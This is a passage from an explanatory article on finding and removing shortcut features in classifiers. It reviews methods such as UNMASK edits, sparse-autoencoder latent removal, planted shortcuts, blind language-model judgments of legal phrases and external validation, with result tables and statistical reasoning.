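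Film reviews show the opposite problem. GPT-4o proposed words such as "terrible" and "excellent", but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test passed the editing step. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, since such words are part of what makes a review negative or positive. But the edits had to keep a negative review negative, so they left other signs of a bad review in place. The classifier may have used "terrible" without needing it. If the editing step tested whether a word is legitimate evidence, it should have rejected insults as shortcuts as readily as it rejected "terrible".

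A judgment about meaning is therefore still needed. In UNMASK, GPT-4o makes most of that judgment in the first step, when it decides which patterns the task doesn't require. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task and its intended solution. Some methods therefore only show experts which features a model relies on and let them decide whether those features are spurious.

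UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes topic and style. Removing a pattern also changes other things in the text, and when several patterns occur together, GPT-4o removes them together, so Δp may overstate the effect of each one. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. The label-checking model could also share the classifier's shortcut. If it treats negation as a sign of contradiction, for example, it may reject good edits that remove a "never".

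Like other repairs based on group labels, the program also needs some counterexamples, both for its second step and for retraining. If the biographies included no male nurses, only the edits would still work.

### What a few labeled examples add

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues removed shortcuts from image classifiers with 50 labeled images (*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, ESANN 2026). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the classifier's last layer and measured how strongly each latent's activity correlated with the shortcut's presence in the labeled images. They then set the most strongly correlated 1% of latents to zero, leaving the classifier itself unchanged.

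The experiments used Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin photographs in which half of the benign tumours but only 0.5% of the malignant ones appear with a coloured bandage. The 50 images all came from one class, with 25 for each value of the shortcut, for example 25 benign tumours with bandages and 25 without. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two image networks. The last column shows the results of last-layer retraining with 100 labelled images, 25 from each of the four groups.

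| Dataset and network | Original | 50 labels, latents removed | 100 labels, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 20.6% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 47.0% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 78.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 58.4% |

On ISIC, the worst group is malignant tumours with bandages, and the method improved accuracy on them without any labeled examples from that group. This is possible because some benign tumours have bandages and others don't. In the ambiguous biographies, all the professors are male and all the nurses are female, so someone would have to find 25 male nurses or 25 female professors elsewhere.

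Ahsan and colleagues used labels to find the shortcut's latents, but they still had to know that bandages and backgrounds were the shortcuts. A judge could name a suspected shortcut from its meaning, and a few labels could then locate its latents more reliably than reading them would.

A few labeled examples can also test a repair that relied on judgment alone. If a classifier gets a share p of a group right, the standard error of that share, measured on n examples, is:

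$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the original SHIFT experiment on Pythia, worst-group accuracy was about 24% before the repair, 76% after a person removed latents, and 89% after retraining. With 50 examples from the worst group, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 88%. The 24% figure is far outside this interval, while 89% is just above it.

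If the two repaired classifiers were tested on separate sets of 50 examples, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.5 points, so a gap of 13 points would not be statistically significant. About 130 examples for each classifier would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Testing both on the same examples usually requires fewer, because they tend to get the same ones wrong.

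Much smaller samples can still reveal a complete failure. Suppose someone tests a repair on ten male nurses and accepts it if the classifier gets at least six right. A classifier with 76% accuracy would fail this test about 7% of the time, and one with 24% accuracy would pass it about 2% of the time.

The examples are hard to find. If 5% of nurses are men, someone has to look through about 1,000 nurses' biographies to find 50 men. They also have to know to look for men, so this test can't reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

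### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can test whether a judge notices unsuspected shortcuts by planting one without telling the judge. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with human judges in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then checked that the classifier had learned the shortcut, counting a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time.

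In their main experiment with people, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some learned beforehand which shortcuts were possible. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
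|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who weren't told about the shortcuts did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who were told, only the participants who saw concept scores rejected them. Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps could highlight a tag that the classifier did not use, which might lead a judge to conclude wrongly that the classifier relied on it.

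In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted shortcuts by choosing which recordings to train on. In one dataset, every clip of applause also contained laughter. Their program extracts the moments that most influence the classifier, and six audio models describe them. A language model then condenses the descriptions into a few concepts and keeps those that appear in at least three of the six models' descriptions.

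Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse on clips without the accompanying sound, which indicates that they had learned the shortcut. The program clearly named laughter, male speech and speaking, but described the fourth shortcut, wind, only as "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had not learned to use the sound of a clock to recognise dogs, and the program correctly did not mention clocks. It produced some odd concepts for other classifiers, such as "explosion" for applause, which a person would have to sort out.

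Bolaños and colleagues used language models to name the sounds, but people decided which were shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested only people. Neither study therefore tests whether a language model would reject a planted shortcut, and a good test would have to check this.

Planting a shortcut works as a test because researchers then know the right answer, which they usually don't for real shortcuts. *TRoVe* (2025) gives this reason for using artificial data to test a method that finds biases in models that interpret sequences of images. But a judge may recognise every planted tag and still approve a shortcut that it shares with the classifier. Researchers should therefore also plant associations that the judge has probably learned, such as between nursing and women.

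Testing a judge on only a few planted shortcuts also leaves its miss rate uncertain. If it catches all five planted shortcuts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. If there are 20 and it catches them all, the upper limit is 14%. These limits apply only to shortcuts similar to the planted ones.

### Asking before the judge sees any correlations

A judge who knows that a feature predicts the label well may look for a reason to keep it. Asking for the judgment before showing the judge how well the feature predicts prevents this. Any later disagreement between the judgment and the data can serve as a warning, as it did in the study of children's breathing tubes.

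*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) used a blind judgment of this kind on UK Employment Tribunal cases. Researchers usually train classifiers that predict legal outcomes on decisions written after the outcome, and phrases such as "claimant failed to" can give the outcome away. The language model DeepSeek flagged 200 of 5,000 three-word phrases as revealing the outcome, without seeing the actual outcomes or how much weight the classifier gave each phrase.

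A law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked 30 of the phrases, also blind. They agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which may be little better than chance. With 30 phrases, each figure has a standard error of eight or nine percentage points. Only ten of the 30 were phrases DeepSeek had not flagged, so the check is weak evidence of how many it missed.

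Watson and colleagues then tested the classifier with and without the flagged phrases, measuring F1 averaged over three outcomes (win, loss and other).

| Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| Flagged phrases deleted at test time | 60.9 |
| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.6 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that the classifier does not need these shortcuts. They may be right, but the score would also stay high if DeepSeek had missed other phrases that reveal the outcome. The phrase "unauthorised deduction from" also seems to have been flagged by mistake. It is part of the name of a common type of claim, and the parties know the type of claim before the tribunal decides.

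*Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (Li, Tan and Liu, 2024) provides some evidence on what a language model gains from seeing the data. Models scored variables using either written descriptions or 16 to 128 examples of the variable's values and the outcome. Descriptions led to better predictions for almost every model and type of task. For classification, the scores based on examples got worse when the number of examples rose from 64 to 128. But the examples replaced the descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that has read a variable's description judges it worse after also seeing the correlation. The paper also measured only how well the chosen variables predicted the outcome, which a shortcut would have improved.

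A better experiment would give the same judge the same descriptions with and without the correlations, and include some known shortcuts. Existing designs, such as the scoring and ranking by Jeong and colleagues, come close to the condition without the correlations. The prompt in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) includes each variable's average, range and share of missing values, but no outcomes for individual cases.

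Hiding the data may not make a language model blind, because it may have seen the data in training. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had to predict the day of the week from a date. Its training data didn't include the test table, but did include 844 records from unrelated tables that contained the same information. Watson and colleagues raise a similar concern about tribunal decisions, which are public. A blind judgment also can't correct a false belief that the judge already holds, such as the one about race and muscle mass.

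### Testing at another site or in another period

A test on data from another hospital or a later year needs class labels but no shortcut labels. Medical researchers recommend such tests more often than they run them. *Are Machine Learning methods effective in detecting undiagnosed atrial fibrillation* reviews 16 studies of models for detecting an irregular heartbeat from patients' records. Seven of the studies chose their candidate predictors mainly from prior knowledge, but only four models were tested on outside data. *Developing and validating a clinical prediction model*, a plan for a study of epilepsy, combines this check with a blind judgment. Clinicians and people affected by epilepsy will agree on at most seven predictors without considering how strongly each predicts the outcome in the data, and the researchers will then test the model on other databases.

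Data from a new source may contain the same shortcut. SNLI is an older dataset for the same task as MultiNLI, and crowdworkers wrote its sentences in much the same way. The repair that raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by almost 13 points didn't change its accuracy on SNLI, which stayed at 80%. Someone who had tested only on SNLI would have concluded that the repair did nothing. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using six surface features, such as length, predicts the labels in SNLI and several other test sets better than chance. A new source is most informative when someone has reason to think the shortcut works differently there.

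A drop in accuracy can also have several causes. Watson and colleagues describe an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights, in which classifiers did worse when researchers trained them on documents written before the judgment. Those documents did not reveal the outcome, but they may also have lacked facts that the court later relied on. Patients at a new hospital may likewise be harder to diagnose for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

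Comparing two classifiers at both sites helps separate these causes. If removing a feature lowers accuracy at the old hospital and raises it at the new one, the feature was probably a shortcut. If removing it lowers accuracy at both, the judge may have rejected a useful feature. UNMASK's result on HANS is this kind of test for a language model's choices, but HANS is an artificial test set, and the researchers already knew which shortcut it was designed to expose.
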